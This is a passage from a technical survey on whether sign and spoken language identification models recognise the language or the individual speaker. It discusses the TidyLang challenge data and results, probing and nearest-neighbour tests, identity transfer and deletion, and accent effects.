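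Even in a well-controlled comparison, the drop in accuracy on new signers can understate how much a classifier uses the shortcut. Gebre's first classifier might have used the signer's body to label all 198 test clips, or only those in which the signing was unclear. Its score would be 95% either way. The 78% score comes from a second classifier, tested on signers who were not in its training data, so we cannot tell from the difference between the two scores how the first one worked.

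Holding out eight signers left the shortcut in the training data, because each of the 11 remaining signers used only one language. The second classifier could therefore also have lowered its training error by learning to recognise them. If it did, it may have labelled some of the new signers by which of the 11 they most resembled. A classifier trained on the same amount of signing without this shortcut might have scored higher than 78% on the eight new signers.

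## Testing the same person in several languages

Gebre concluded in 2015 that researchers would need clips of the same signers in two or more sign languages to find out whether a classifier recognises languages or bodies. Testing on people who were not in the training data prevents the classifier from relying on individuals it has already seen, but the Greek signers may still differ from the British ones in build, age or studio. A bilingual signer has the same build in both languages, and if one team films her in both on the same afternoon, her age, the camera and the lighting stay the same too. If a classifier can then tell her Greek Sign Language clips from her British Sign Language ones, it must be using something about how she signs.

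Including the same person in several languages weakens the lookup shortcut most when each person has about the same number of clips in each language. If Eleni has 90 clips in Greek Sign Language and ten in British Sign Language, a rule that labels all her clips as Greek Sign Language is still right for 90% of them.

### How Tidy-X was built

Speech researchers already have recordings of the same people speaking several languages. Universities in Switzerland, Germany, Australia and the United States organised the TidyLang Challenge for Odyssey 2026, a workshop on speaker and language recognition.

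The challenge's dataset, Tidy-X, contains 321,711 clips from 4,474 multilingual contributors to Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud. Speakers average 72 clips of about five seconds each.

Common Voice gives each contributor an ID, but several people may record under the same one. Suppose a Greek woman records Greek and her English husband records English on the same account. The data would then appear to contain one person speaking two languages, when each person speaks only one in the recordings. *TidyVoice* checked for such cases with a network trained to recognise speakers, and removed an ID if many pairs of its clips in different languages had a voice similarity below 0.2. This eliminated 433 of the 4,907 multilingual IDs, about 9%.

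The filter may have removed some real bilinguals whose voices change a lot between languages. It may also have kept some couples or relatives who sound alike, so a few of the remaining 4,474 "speakers" may be more than one person. For clips in a single language, the creators used a stricter threshold of 0.4.

Testing the same person in several languages probably also weakens the link between language and recording conditions, since many volunteers will have used the same microphone and room for each language.

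### Naming a language and comparing two recordings

In the identification task, systems choose the language of each clip from 35 languages in the training data. The main metric is macro accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each language. Micro accuracy is the share of all clips that a system labels correctly. If a test has 900 English clips and 100 Welsh ones, a system that always answers "English" has a micro accuracy of 90% but a macro accuracy of 50%.

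The imbalance in real data can be far greater. *TidyVoiceX2_ASV* (TidyVoice2026 Challenge, 2026), which supplied evaluation data for TidyLang, has 49,995 clips in English and seven in Luganda. If a test used every clip, one mistake on a Luganda clip would lower macro accuracy by about the same amount as 7,142 mistakes on English clips.

The verification task uses 40 languages that are not in the training data. A system receives 20 to 65 seconds of reference recordings, called the enrolment, and a separate test clip, and scores how likely the two are to be in the same language. The metric is the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the system is as likely to reject a matching trial as to accept a non-matching one. Suppose five trials with matching languages score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five with different languages score 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.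 At a threshold of 0.55, the system wrongly rejects one matching trial and wrongly accepts one non-matching trial. Both error rates are one in five, so the EER is 20%.

Verification systems often score a trial by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Anything the embeddings encode can affect this score, including the voice. The table shows an invented system in which a matching language contributes 0.4 to the score and a matching voice contributes 0.6.

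| Trial | Correct decision | Score | Possible in nested data |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Same person, same language | Accept | 1.0 | Yes |
| Different people, same language | Accept | 0.4 | Yes |
| Different people, different languages | Reject | 0.0 | Yes |
| Same person, different languages | Reject | 0.6 | No |

On nested data, a threshold of 0.2 separates the trials perfectly and the EER is zero. On crossed data with equal numbers of all four kinds of trial, a threshold of 0.5 rejects half of the matching trials and accepts half of the others, so the EER is 50%, no better than guessing, although the embeddings are the same. The problem is visible only in the trials with one person in two languages.

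### Were the evaluation speakers new?

The TidyVoice2026 Challenge states that the 2,183 speakers in its evaluation collection of 205,773 clips are different from those in Tidy-X, so systems could not have learned from the training data which languages these people use. However, the TidyLang Challenge did not restrict what data pretrained models had processed before the competition, and for some models that data might have included recordings of the same people.

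The speaker counts for each language add up to 4,905, an average of 2.2 languages per person. Since everyone recorded at least two, at least three quarters of them must have recorded exactly two. English was one of the languages for 71% of the speakers.

Some languages have so few speakers that crossing does not fully separate person from language. Five languages, including Ligurian and Cantonese, have only one speaker each. Any two Ligurian recordings from this collection are therefore of the same person, and a system that compared only voices would correctly accept a trial that paired them.

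The collection also does not cover the whole evaluation, since it has 62 languages and the two tasks together cover 75. Only 25 of those 62 are among the 40 languages that the TidyVoice2026 Challenge's *TidyVoiceX_ASV* (2025) lists for Tidy-X. If the identification test covered all 35 languages as announced, the clips for at least ten of them must have come from elsewhere. The collection's description does not give their source, so it is unclear whether those speakers were also new. The organisers updated the collection in April 2026, so it may differ from the version they used in the competition.

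It is also unclear how the verification trials paired speakers with languages. The TidyLang Challenge's *Evaluation Plan* does not specify how many trials have the same person on both sides. The *Challenge Description* had announced tests of "a new language spoken by a known speaker", the case where inferring the language from the speaker's identity would mislead a system most. But a system could know speakers who were absent from training only from the enrolment recordings. The organisers have since released the trial lists, and the collection's recordings are sorted by speaker and language. Teams that kept their scores could therefore count their errors on each kind of trial without retraining their systems.

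### Results

The TidyLang Challenge organisers' baseline uses wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained without language labels. It combines the outputs of the model's last eight layers (17 to 24) into an embedding of 256 numbers and learns to classify languages with a margin loss. *Baseline Systems* reports a macro accuracy of 40.25%, a micro accuracy of 75.76% and an EER of 34.7%.

*Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss*, by Fang, He and Jiang, describes an entry that did much better. Its main encoder, ECAPA-TDNN, had been trained to identify languages on VoxLingua107, a collection of speech in 107 languages. Fang and colleagues trained it further on Tidy-X, adding noise or echo to most of the clips. For verification, they discarded the classifier and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. They also tried XLS-R, an encoder pretrained on 436,000 hours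 of unlabelled speech.

*LLM-Based Language Verification and Multimodal Ensemble for Spoken Language Recognition* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning system. For identification, the system combines several models, some of which use only the audio.

| System | Macro accuracy | Micro accuracy | EER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 40.25% | 75.76% | 34.70% |
| Fang and colleagues, XLS-R | 65.71% | 81.63% | – |
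| Fang and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN, standard margin loss | 85.95% | 90.96% | 17.08% |
| Fang and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN, alternative margin loss | 85.91% | 91.73% | 16.39% |
| Olev and Alumäe | 96.8% | – | 3.1% |

The scores may not all come from the same clips. The organisers measured the baseline's identification accuracy on the validation data, but Fang and colleagues do not specify whether they used validation or evaluation data. Some validation speakers may also have appeared in the training data. In the original version of Tidy-X, no speaker is in both groups, since the 3,666 training speakers and 808 validation speakers add up to the full 4,474. The TidyLang Challenge's *Challenge Task* gives the same numbers but also states that the challenge divided the data differently.

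### Comparing transcripts

For verification, the winners transcribed the enrolment recording and the test clip with several speech recognisers, then had a large language model judge from the transcripts whether the two were in the same language. The model received different instructions depending on how coherent the enrolment transcripts were.

The transcripts can be useful even if no recogniser supports the language. For example, an Italian recogniser given Ligurian might produce Italian words and near-words that make little sense together. It would probably make similar mistakes on another Ligurian clip and quite different ones on a Swahili clip. A language model might detect the resemblance between the Ligurian transcripts or recognise some of the distorted words.

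A transcript leaves out the pitch and timbre of the voice and most of the background sound. If Eleni speaks Ligurian in one recording and Swahili in the other, the transcripts contain almost no evidence that the speaker is the same. Some traces can remain, because her pronunciation affects which mistakes the recognisers make. Olev and Alumäe then combine the transcript evidence with acoustic evidence, which may contain more information about the voice. The 3.1% EER is for this combination, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the voice.

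### A system that uses the speaker's identity

Penagarikano, Rodriguez-Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Aware Language Verification Based on Attentive Pooling, Mixture of Experts*, took almost the opposite approach. Their system estimates the probability that the same person is speaking in both recordings and uses it to decide how to compare the languages. It has two scoring components, or "experts", one for recordings of the same speaker and one for recordings of different speakers. If *p* is the estimated probability that the speaker is the same, the final score is in effect

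*p* × (same-speaker score) + (1 − *p*) × (different-speaker score).

The invented system in the earlier table shows why this could help. No single threshold works for all four kinds of trial. But when both samples come from the same person, the scores are 1.0 for matching languages and 0.6 for different ones, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. When the samples come from different people, the scores are 0.4 and 0.0, so a threshold of 0.2 works. The embeddings contain enough information to identify matching languages as long as the system knows whether the two samples come from the same person.

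This method depends on crossed training data. In nested data, two recordings of the same person are always in the same language, so the same-speaker expert could learn to accept every trial. The method's use in the challenge also suggests that Penagarikano and colleagues expected both same-speaker and different-speaker trials.

In *Subtract to Clean, Add to Enrich*, Farhadipour (2026) tries to separate speaker information from language information within one model. Farhadipour, the contact for the challenge's baseline, describes the speaker-identity shortcut as an established problem and reports 94.16% accuracy on language identification. Measuring how much the separation helped would require comparing this accuracy with that of the same model without it.

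The ISCA Archive (2026), which publishes the Odyssey proceedings, lists these four papers but no summary of the challenge by its organisers. Such a summary could have compared every system on the same clips and reported errors separately for same-speaker and different-speaker trials.

### What the scores say about the shortcut

Speaker lookup could hardly explain a macro accuracy of 96.8% on new speakers. At best, a system could match a new speaker to the training speaker who sounds most similar, but that person also uses at least two languages. Even if the system knew which two languages an evaluation speaker used, it would still have to choose between them for each clip. The winning system must therefore be using other differences between the clips, most plausibly the languages themselves or how well each person speaks them.

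The baseline's low score is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. Its micro accuracy is 35 points higher than its macro accuracy, so it must have done far better on common languages than on rare ones. A system could get roughly the same two scores by labelling every clip correctly in 14 of the 35 languages and every clip wrongly in the other 21, if those 14 languages had three quarters of the clips. A model with very few examples of a language may fail to learn it for reasons unrelated to the speakers, or because it learned the voices of the few people who recorded it. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

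Pretraining also made a large difference. With the same loss and training data, replacing XLS-R with ECAPA-TDNN raised macro accuracy from 65.71% to 85.95%. The two encoders have different designs, so this does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but ECAPA-TDNN had the advantage of having already been trained to identify languages. The closed condition, which every team had to enter, prohibited training on VoxLingua but allowed public pretrained models. ECAPA-TDNN's 107 training languages probably included many of the 40 that were supposed to be unseen.

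A more basic limitation is that every team trained on Tidy-X, which is itself crossed, so the shortcut was already less useful during training. The challenge did not measure how much the same systems would have relied on the shortcut after training on ordinary nested data.

### A matched comparison

Measuring that would require training the same model separately on a nested set and a crossed set that are otherwise as similar as possible. Suppose 100 people have each recorded 40 clips in Greek and 40 in English. For the nested set, a researcher keeps only the Greek clips of 50 randomly chosen people and only the English clips of the other 50, which gives 2,000 clips in each language.

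One crossed set would have 20 Greek and 20 English clips from each of the 100 people. It has as many people and clips as the nested set, but twice as many voices in each language, so a model trained on it might do better because it heard more people speak Greek. A second crossed set, with all 80 clips from 50 of the people, has the same number of voices per language as the nested set but fewer people overall. If the model does better with both crossed sets than with the nested one, the number of voices is unlikely to be the reason.

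| Training set | People | Clips per person | Voices per language | Total clips |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Nested | 100 | 40 in one language | 50 | 4,000 |
| Crossed, same number of people | 100 | 20 in each language | 100 | 4,000 |
| Crossed, same voices per language | 50 | 40 in each language | 50 | 4,000 |

The researcher should choose at random which language each person keeps. If the nested set had only native speakers and everyone in the crossed sets spoke both languages, the sets would also differ in accent. All versions of the model should start from the same pretrained weights, preferably from a model that has not already learned to identify languages. The researcher should also repeat the training with different random choices of people. This should be feasible, since Fang and colleagues trained their system on a single graphics card.

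The most informative test of the nested model would use the clips that the researcher left out of training. If the training set included Eleni only in Greek, the model would be tested on her English clips. Suppose it correctly identifies 85% of English clips by new speakers but only 60% of English clips by people who appeared in training only in Greek. A model that ignored identity should not do worse on familiar voices, so this gap would be direct evidence that speaker identity had caused errors. With more than two languages, the researcher could also check whether the model tends to mislabel a person's clips as the language that person spoke in the training set.

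Verification results should also be split by person. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for the reverse task of recognising speakers across languages, where the baseline's EER ranged from 0.88% when language differences helped to 5.19% when they misled it. For language verification, the hardest comparison would be between different people speaking one language and one person speaking two. Errors on all four kinds of trial should be reported at one shared threshold, because separate EERs for same-person and different-person trials would each use their own threshold. In the invented example above, both of those EERs would be zero while the overall EER was 50%.

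Tidy-X consists of read speech, so the result might not apply to conversation or broadcasts. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (2025) tests existing language identification tools on 171 hours of UNESCO radio recordings from 1952 to 1980, which cover 20 languages and include some multilingual speakers. Recordings like these could show whether a model that passes the matched comparison also works on older, less uniform material.

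### Bilingual signers

Equivalent data for signing are harder to find. Neither Spreadthesign nor the Dicta-Sign recordings that Gebre used are documented as having the same signers in several sign languages. A suitable corpus may exist, but none of the sign language identification studies described so far tested a classifier on one.

A small test set of bilingual signers could still help show whether SignCLIP identifies a language by recognizing the individual signer. The signers would have to appear in its training data, because the model can't have learned to associate anyone else with a language. Researchers could ask Spreadthesign team members who know a second sign language to record the same concepts in both languages, with the same camera and background. If SignCLIP identified a Greek team member's Greek Sign Language clips correctly but also labelled most of that person's British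 Sign Language clips as Greek, it would probably be relying on the signer's identity. New recordings in the signer's usual language are needed as a control because a change of camera could also affect the results.

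## Finding identity inside an embedding

Clips of bilingual people would show whether a model mislabels somebody who changes language, but such clips are scarce for signing. Researchers can also examine the embeddings directly to test whether they contain the person's identity and, separately, whether the model's language decision depends on that identity.

Whether an embedding contains a signer's identity does not settle whether the model used that identity to determine the language. A model might encode Eleni's build in detail and still identify her language from her signing. Or it could recognise Eleni in an early layer, associate her with Greek, and pass only the language on to later layers. The final embedding would then contain nothing that identifies her, even though the model had used her identity to determine the language.

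### Training a probe to name the person

A probe is a small classifier used to test what information an embedding contains. To probe for identity, a researcher freezes the model's weights and embeds clips of, say, ten Greek signers. The researcher then trains the probe to name the signer from some of each person's embeddings and tests it on the rest. Unlike in a person-disjoint test, the same people have to appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe can only name people it was trained on. The two sets should preferably come from different recording sessions, or the probe may tell signers apart by the room or the camera.

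Random guessing among ten equally frequent signers is right 10% of the time. If a probe scores higher, the embedding contains identity information, but the model may not have learned to represent it, since the input poses already reflect the signer's build. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much identity information passes through without learning.

Most of the probe's accuracy may also come from its own ability to memorise labels, rather than from how the embedding represents identity. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's argument that researchers need a control task to rule this out. For signers, the researcher could assign each sign in the vocabulary an arbitrary name, so that every clip of "umbrella" has the label "person 3" whoever makes the sign. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.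 If it predicts them almost as well as the signers' real names, its accuracy on the real names is little evidence of how the embedding represents people.

### Why the probe should stay within one language

Suppose a researcher trained one probe to identify every signer in a collection of 41 languages with eight signers each. Random guessing among the 328 people would be right 0.3% of the time. If the embedding identified the language perfectly but contained nothing about individuals, the probe could guess among the eight signers of that language and be right 12.5% of the time, or 41 times chance. If the probe only had to distinguish signers of one language, the same embedding would still give 12.5%, which is exactly chance.

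On nested data, where each person uses only one language, a language probe can score 100% on new clips of the same people even if the embedding contains only identity, because the probe can learn which language each person uses.

De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022), in *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*, trained contrastive speech models on English, French or both. They probed embeddings of single speech sounds from Common Voice. The language probe was wrong 8.2% of the time for the bilingual model, compared with about 21% for the two monolingual models and 50% for guessing. They report splitting the sounds 85 to 15 between training and testing, but don't mention keeping each speaker's sounds in one set. The probes may therefore have identified the language of some sounds from voices that were also in the training set.

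A stricter version of the probe makes that explanation less likely for the bilingual model. When de Seyssel and colleagues forced the probe to use as few of the embedding's 256 numbers as possible, it used one and was wrong only 13.2% of the time. A linear probe can do little more with one number than set a threshold, so it cannot have memorised a long list of speakers. With the English-only model, the error rate under the same restriction was 49.4%. The bilingual model seems to have encoded a general difference between the English and French recordings, either in the languages or in something else the speakers of each language shared.

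### Identity in movement

Much of the evidence on signing concerns the movement data given to a model, before any embedding is computed. In *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature*, Bigand, Prigent and colleagues (2021) used motion capture, which tracks markers on the body, to record six deaf signers of French Sign Language. Each signer described the same 24 pictures. The researchers kept the first five seconds of each description and summarised it with statistics such as the average position of each marker, how much its speed varied, and how closely pairs of markers moved together. From these statistics, a linear classifier identified the signer of clips it had not been trained on.

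They removed physical differences in three cumulative steps. The first divided each signer's coordinates by that person's relative size. The second took each signer's recorded pose, standing with arms outstretched, subtracted it from every frame, and added the average pose of all six signers. The third did the same with each signer's average posture while signing.

| Data | Signers identified correctly |
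|---|---:|
| Original movement | 95.1% |
| Same size | 95.1% |
| Same size and body shape | 93.8% |
| Same size, body shape and average posture | 86.8% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

Bigand and colleagues conclude that movement alone identifies a signer, but the last figure probably also reflects some body shape. Their second and third steps use the same kind of subtraction as SignCLIP's anonymised poses, which leaves a longer arm detectable once the signer moves it. They also chose the number of classifier components that gave the best accuracy on the test clips. With 24 components instead of 69, accuracy was 79.2%, still almost five times chance.

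SignCLIP's adjustment for position and shoulder width corresponds roughly to the first step, which made no difference here. Its input therefore probably contains plenty of information about who is signing, although poses estimated from video are less precise than motion capture. Its embeddings may or may not retain that information. The closest published evidence is the Turkish experiment described earlier, in which Moryossef and colleagues in effect ran a probe within one language and identified the signer 80% of the time.

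### Identity in speech embeddings

There is more evidence for speech. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, Elbanna (2023) found that a simple classifier identified speakers significantly better from the embeddings of several kinds of self-supervised model than from traditional acoustic measurements. These models learn from unlabelled audio, so nobody had trained them to recognise speakers.

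Contrastive models encode speaker identity even when it does not help them rule out wrong answers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, probed two models trained with wrong candidates drawn only from the same speaker as the correct answer. Given the embedding of a hundredth of a second of speech, a linear probe on the larger model picked the wrong speaker out of 40 only 0.45% of the time. Liu and colleagues say it is still unexplained how the models come to encode the speaker. Shen and colleagues report 94.5% accuracy in identifying speakers from the best layer of wav2vec 2.0, which takes its wrong candidates from the same utterance. Both studies used audiobook recordings, so their probes may have identified some readers partly by their microphones.

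*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests embeddings meant for general sounds. On all four models, probes identified the speaker more often than the 20% expected from guessing among five. CLAP's embeddings revealed the most about the speaker. CLAP is trained to match audio with text, much as SignCLIP matches video with text. The differences between the models in the middle of the ranking were too small to be reliable.

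A probe can identify speakers accurately even if the speaker accounts for little of the embedding. Shen and colleagues' probe for speech sounds was only 70.3% accurate, but that score can't be compared with the speaker score because the tasks differ in difficulty. They therefore also used an "encoding probe", which works in the opposite direction and predicts the embedding from the speaker's name, the speech sound and acoustic measurements such as pitch. To measure what one of these contributes beyond the others, they leave it out and see how much worse the prediction becomes.

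In wav2vec 2.0, leaving out the speaker's name worsened the encoding probe's predictions less than leaving out the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements. After further training to recognise speakers, the name accounted for almost everything in the top layers, but an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there. So an ordinary probe can succeed using information that makes up a tiny part of the embedding. But the encoding probe may understate identity, because pitch and the other acoustic measurements also differ between speakers. It also measures only statistical association, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show what the model uses.

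### Looking at nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour test needs no probe. For each clip, the researcher finds the clip with the most similar embedding and records whether the two share the person, the language or both. In crossed data, if Eleni's Greek clips are usually closer to her British clips than to Nikos's Greek clips, the embedding represents the person more strongly than the language.

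In nested data, Eleni has no British clips, and her other Greek clips match the query in both signer and language. The researcher can then exclude her other clips from the search and check whether the nearest remaining clip is Greek. *Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* uses this control when looking up signs. On an Indian collection with ten signers, the nearest clip showed the correct sign for 96.1% of queries when clips of the same signer were available. Excluding those clips lowered accuracy by 20.8 points. With a second encoder, which processes the body and each hand separately, accuracy fell by 13.5 points from 97.6%.

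As with the Bangla hand signs, recognising the person does not reveal the sign, so the loss more likely arises because a person repeats a sign in much the same way, often in the same recording conditions. Excluding the signer also leaves fewer correct clips to find.

The study includes an untrained encoder as a control. With one example of each of the 262 Indian signs, all by other signers, the untrained encoder found the correct sign 13.5% of the time and the trained one 59.9%. Guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time, but comparing the trained encoder with chance would overstate the effect of training because the poses already provide some of the information.

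Excluding the signer is a reliable check on language identification only if the encoder was not trained on any of the people in the clips. The encoder in the retrieval study was trained only on American signers, but SignCLIP was trained on many clips with the Greek tag. If Eleni and Nikos are both in its training data, their shared tag may have pulled their embeddings together during training, even if the model distinguishes their clips from British ones only by the signers' bodies. Nikos's clips could then be the nearest neighbours of Eleni's even if her signing contributed nothing to the match.

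Researchers can also compare average similarities. *Kinematics-Centric Continuous Sign Language Retrieval with Gloss-Guided Boundary-Aware Alignment* (2026) compares different people signing the same sentence with one person signing different sentences. In Chinese Sign Language, embeddings based on a three-dimensional body model gave a higher similarity than embeddings based on ordinary video when different people signed the same sentence, and a lower similarity when one person signed different sentences. *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models* (2026) always compares two different people, whether they make the same sign or two similar ones, so a shared signer cannot raise the similarity of either kind of pair.

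*How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (2025) applies SignCLIP to clips of an American instructor and a student who each repeated three signs. Clips of the same sign had an average similarity of 0.963 for the student and 0.942 for the instructor. These figures compare each person only with themselves. Measuring how much identity information the embeddings contain would also require the similarity between the two people's clips of the same sign, and many more than two people.

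### Changing the person in a clip

Probes and neighbours show what an embedding contains, but testing what the model uses requires changing the person and keeping everything else the same. Voice conversion can give a Greek recording a different voice, and appearance transfer can give a pose sequence a different body. If the model then labels many of the Greek clips as British, the new voice or body may have influenced the label.

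Conversion also changes things other than identity. Moryossef and colleagues trained a network on original poses, then tested it on poses in which they had replaced the signers' bodies but not their hands. Its accuracy in recognising signs fell from 81.0% to 65.8% with an average body. It was 71.5% when they used ten other people's bodies and took a majority vote over the ten answers. The signs were still the same, so even a model that ignored identity could give different answers after such a transfer. Training on a mixture of original and transferred poses reduced the drop in accuracy to about three points, but a researcher who retrains the model is no longer diagnosing the original one.

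Transferring poses to other people's bodies can also leave traces of the original signer's identity. A classifier trained and tested on the transferred poses still identified the original signer 52% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. A language model whose answers stayed the same after this transfer could therefore still be using the signer's identity.

Methods that remove more of the identity tend to distort the movement more. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) studies everyday actions rather than signing. A classifier identified the person in the original skeletons 85% of the time. Two versions of the paper's method reduced this to 6% and 12%, with mean squared errors in the movement of 0.012 and 0.011. An alternative network reduced it to 3%, but with an error of 0.083. These low figures do not guarantee that the identifying information is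 gone, because a classifier retrained on the converted skeletons might identify more people.

In *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025) tested five voice-disguising systems on 223 American speakers by searching for the original speaker among the nearest neighbours of each disguised clip. The top match was the right person 12.3% of the time for the weakest system and 0.7% for the strongest, close to the 0.5% for random matching. The systems were trained mainly on English speech, so using one on Greek might make the pronunciation more English, which alone could change a language classifier's answer.

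Comparing two conversions avoids much of this problem. The researcher converts Eleni's Greek clips once to the body or voice of another Greek person and once to that of a British person. Both versions undergo the same processing, so if the second gets more "British" answers, that is better evidence that identity matters. None of the conversion studies described here reports language identification on its converted clips.

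### Deleting identity from the embedding

A researcher can also remove identity after the model has produced an embedding. Liu and colleagues average the embeddings of each speaker and find the directions in which these averages differ most. They then remove those directions. If *z* is an embedding and *v* is a direction of length 1, the new embedding is

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *v*)*v*.

For example, if *z* is (3, 4) and the speakers differ only along (1, 0), the new embedding is (0, 4).

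When Liu and colleagues deleted all 40 directions in the larger of their contrastive models, the speaker probe's error rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the error for speech sounds hardly changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. The deletion was therefore selective, but it left some speaker information, since guessing among 40 speakers would be wrong 97.5% of the time. When they derived the directions from 251 other speakers, the probe still identified the speaker correctly in about a third of the clips.

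Deletion worked so well because the directions for speakers and speech sounds were nearly at right angles. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) measures how close such directions are to right angles, with a score of 1 meaning that removing one kind of information leaves the other untouched. The result can depend on how researchers estimate the directions, so *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares several estimation methods on the same speech model.

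Speakers and speech sounds are crossed because everyone uses nearly all the sounds of their language, but signers and languages usually are not. The invented averages below show what can go wrong without crossing.

| Signer | Average embedding | After subtracting the language's average |
|---|---|---|
| Eleni (Greek) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Nikos (Greek) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Ruth (British) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
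| Tom (British) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

The four signers differ most in the first number, which is the same for everyone who uses a language. If the researcher deleted it, the model could no longer identify the language, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on identity. Subtracting each language's average before looking for identity leaves only differences in the second number, which distinguishes people within a language.

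Deleting the second number avoids that mistake but can miss the shortcut. The model might have calculated the first number by identifying the four signers and mapping each one to a language. The final embedding would not show this, so the researcher would have to delete identity from an earlier layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether the language labels changed. With nested data, even this test can't separate a trait shared by all the Greek signers from the language itself.

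Any deletion removes information, so the test also needs a control. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) removes one direction, associated with accent, from the embeddings of a language identification model. This improved the identification of English spoken by non-native speakers, while removing 20 random directions did not. A test of identity could use the same design, preferably with random directions that account for as much of the embeddings' variance as the identity directions do. Otherwise, deleting the identity directions might do more damage only because it removes more variance.

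### A worked example

Suppose two models each label the language correctly in 980 of 1,000 Greek clips. A probe trained on either model's embeddings identifies the signer 90% of the time, against 10% by guessing. Both models' embeddings therefore contain information about the signer's identity, but the probe cannot show whether either model uses it to choose the language. To test this, the researcher replaces the signer's body in each clip, using bodies of Greek and British signers that differ about equally from the original signer's.

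| Body in the clip | Model A: labelled Greek | Model B: labelled Greek |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original signer | 980 | 980 |
| Another Greek signer from the training data | 900 | 900 |
| A British signer from the training data | 895 | 430 |
| A British signer absent from the training data | 890 | 850 |

Both models lose 80 clips when the new body is Greek. The transfer itself probably causes that loss, which alone would not be evidence of a shortcut. With a familiar British body, model A loses only five more clips, but model B loses another 470, so model B's answers depend heavily on the body. Most of the effect disappears when the British signer is absent from the training data, so model B must mainly be recognising individuals. The remaining 50-clip difference could come from traits that the British signers share.

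Model A passes this test, but the transfer changed only the body. If a new probe could still identify the original signers from the transferred clips, model A might be using the rhythm of their signing to distinguish them. Testing that would require changing the rhythm too, but languages may also differ in rhythm, so a change in the labels would be harder to attribute to the signer.

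## Accent as a cue between speaker and language

Suppose Pieter, whose first language is Dutch, speaks English to a model that has never processed his voice. The model cannot identify the language by recognizing him, but it may still label the clip as Dutch because he pronounces English with many of the sounds that Dutch speakers in the training data use in Dutch. A person-disjoint split would not reveal this problem if everyone in the test set spoke their first language, because their accents would then match the correct label.

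An accent belongs to the speaker, as a voice does, but a whole group shares it, and most recordings of that group are in one language. Ghorbani (2023), in *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models*, found accent information in the embeddings of both language-identification and speaker-identification models. Recording the same people in several languages does not necessarily remove the cue, because multilingual speakers like those in the TidyLang Challenge may carry an accent from one language into another.

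### What models output for accented speech

Kukk and Alumäe (2022), in *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech*, tested models trained on VoxLingua107, a dataset of speech from YouTube videos. Their best purely acoustic model identified Estonian in 99.6% of clips by native speakers but only 51.8% by non-native speakers. Both sets of clips came from the same studio collection, so differences in recording conditions are unlikely to explain the gap. Accuracy was lower for speakers who rated their own Estonian as weaker.

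The model can also misidentify the language of native speakers. In a collection of native English speech, it was right 35% of the time for a speaker with a distinctive Indian accent and 100% of the time for one with no marked regional features.

These scores do not show which languages the model chose instead. In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) found that when ECAPA-TDNN, also trained on VoxLingua107, misidentified accented speech, it often chose the speaker's first language or a related one. Dutch accounted for 82.6% of its errors on Dutch-accented English, and Portuguese for half of its errors on Brazilian-accented English. It often mistook Filipino-accented English for Tagalog or Cebuano. The pattern also appeared in German, where Polish accounted for a third of the errors on Polish-accented speech.

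These are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often the model misidentified each group's language. Its accuracy was 73% to 88% on mainstream English accents in two collections, and 56% to 57% on accents influenced by another language. Accuracy likewise fell from 93.4% to 61.3% for German and from 97.5% to 80.1% for French.

### Reversing blocks of speech

Bafna and Wiesner suspected that the models used short sound patterns, which a speaker can carry over from a first language, and made little use of words. To test this, they cut clips of at least ten seconds into equal chunks and reversed the order of the chunks, with the sound within each chunk still running forwards. With quarter-second chunks, "umbrella" might become something like "la-brel-um". A model that depends on words should do much worse on the reordered clips, whereas one that only counts short sound patterns should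 hardly be affected.

The test covered ECAPA-TDNN and two much larger models, MMS and GEO. MMS is a speech model from Meta that was further trained in language identification. GEO started from the same pretrained model but was first trained to predict where a speaker came from. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on English spoken with non-American accents.

| Chunk length | ECAPA-TDNN | MMS | GEO |
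|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 seconds | −4.4% | −5.6% | −37.0% |
| 0.5 seconds | −1.9% | −0.9% | −15.8% |
| 1 second | +0.7% | +1.1% | −6.0% |
| 2 seconds | −0.2% | −0.4% | −3.2% |
| 4 seconds | +0.4% | 0.0% | −2.4% |

ECAPA-TDNN and MMS did almost as well when the words were broken into pieces, so they cannot have relied much on longer words or on word order. Their design may partly explain this, since ECAPA-TDNN pools its measurements over the whole clip and ignores their order. However, the test leaves some words intact, because a short word such as "the" can fit inside a quarter of a second.

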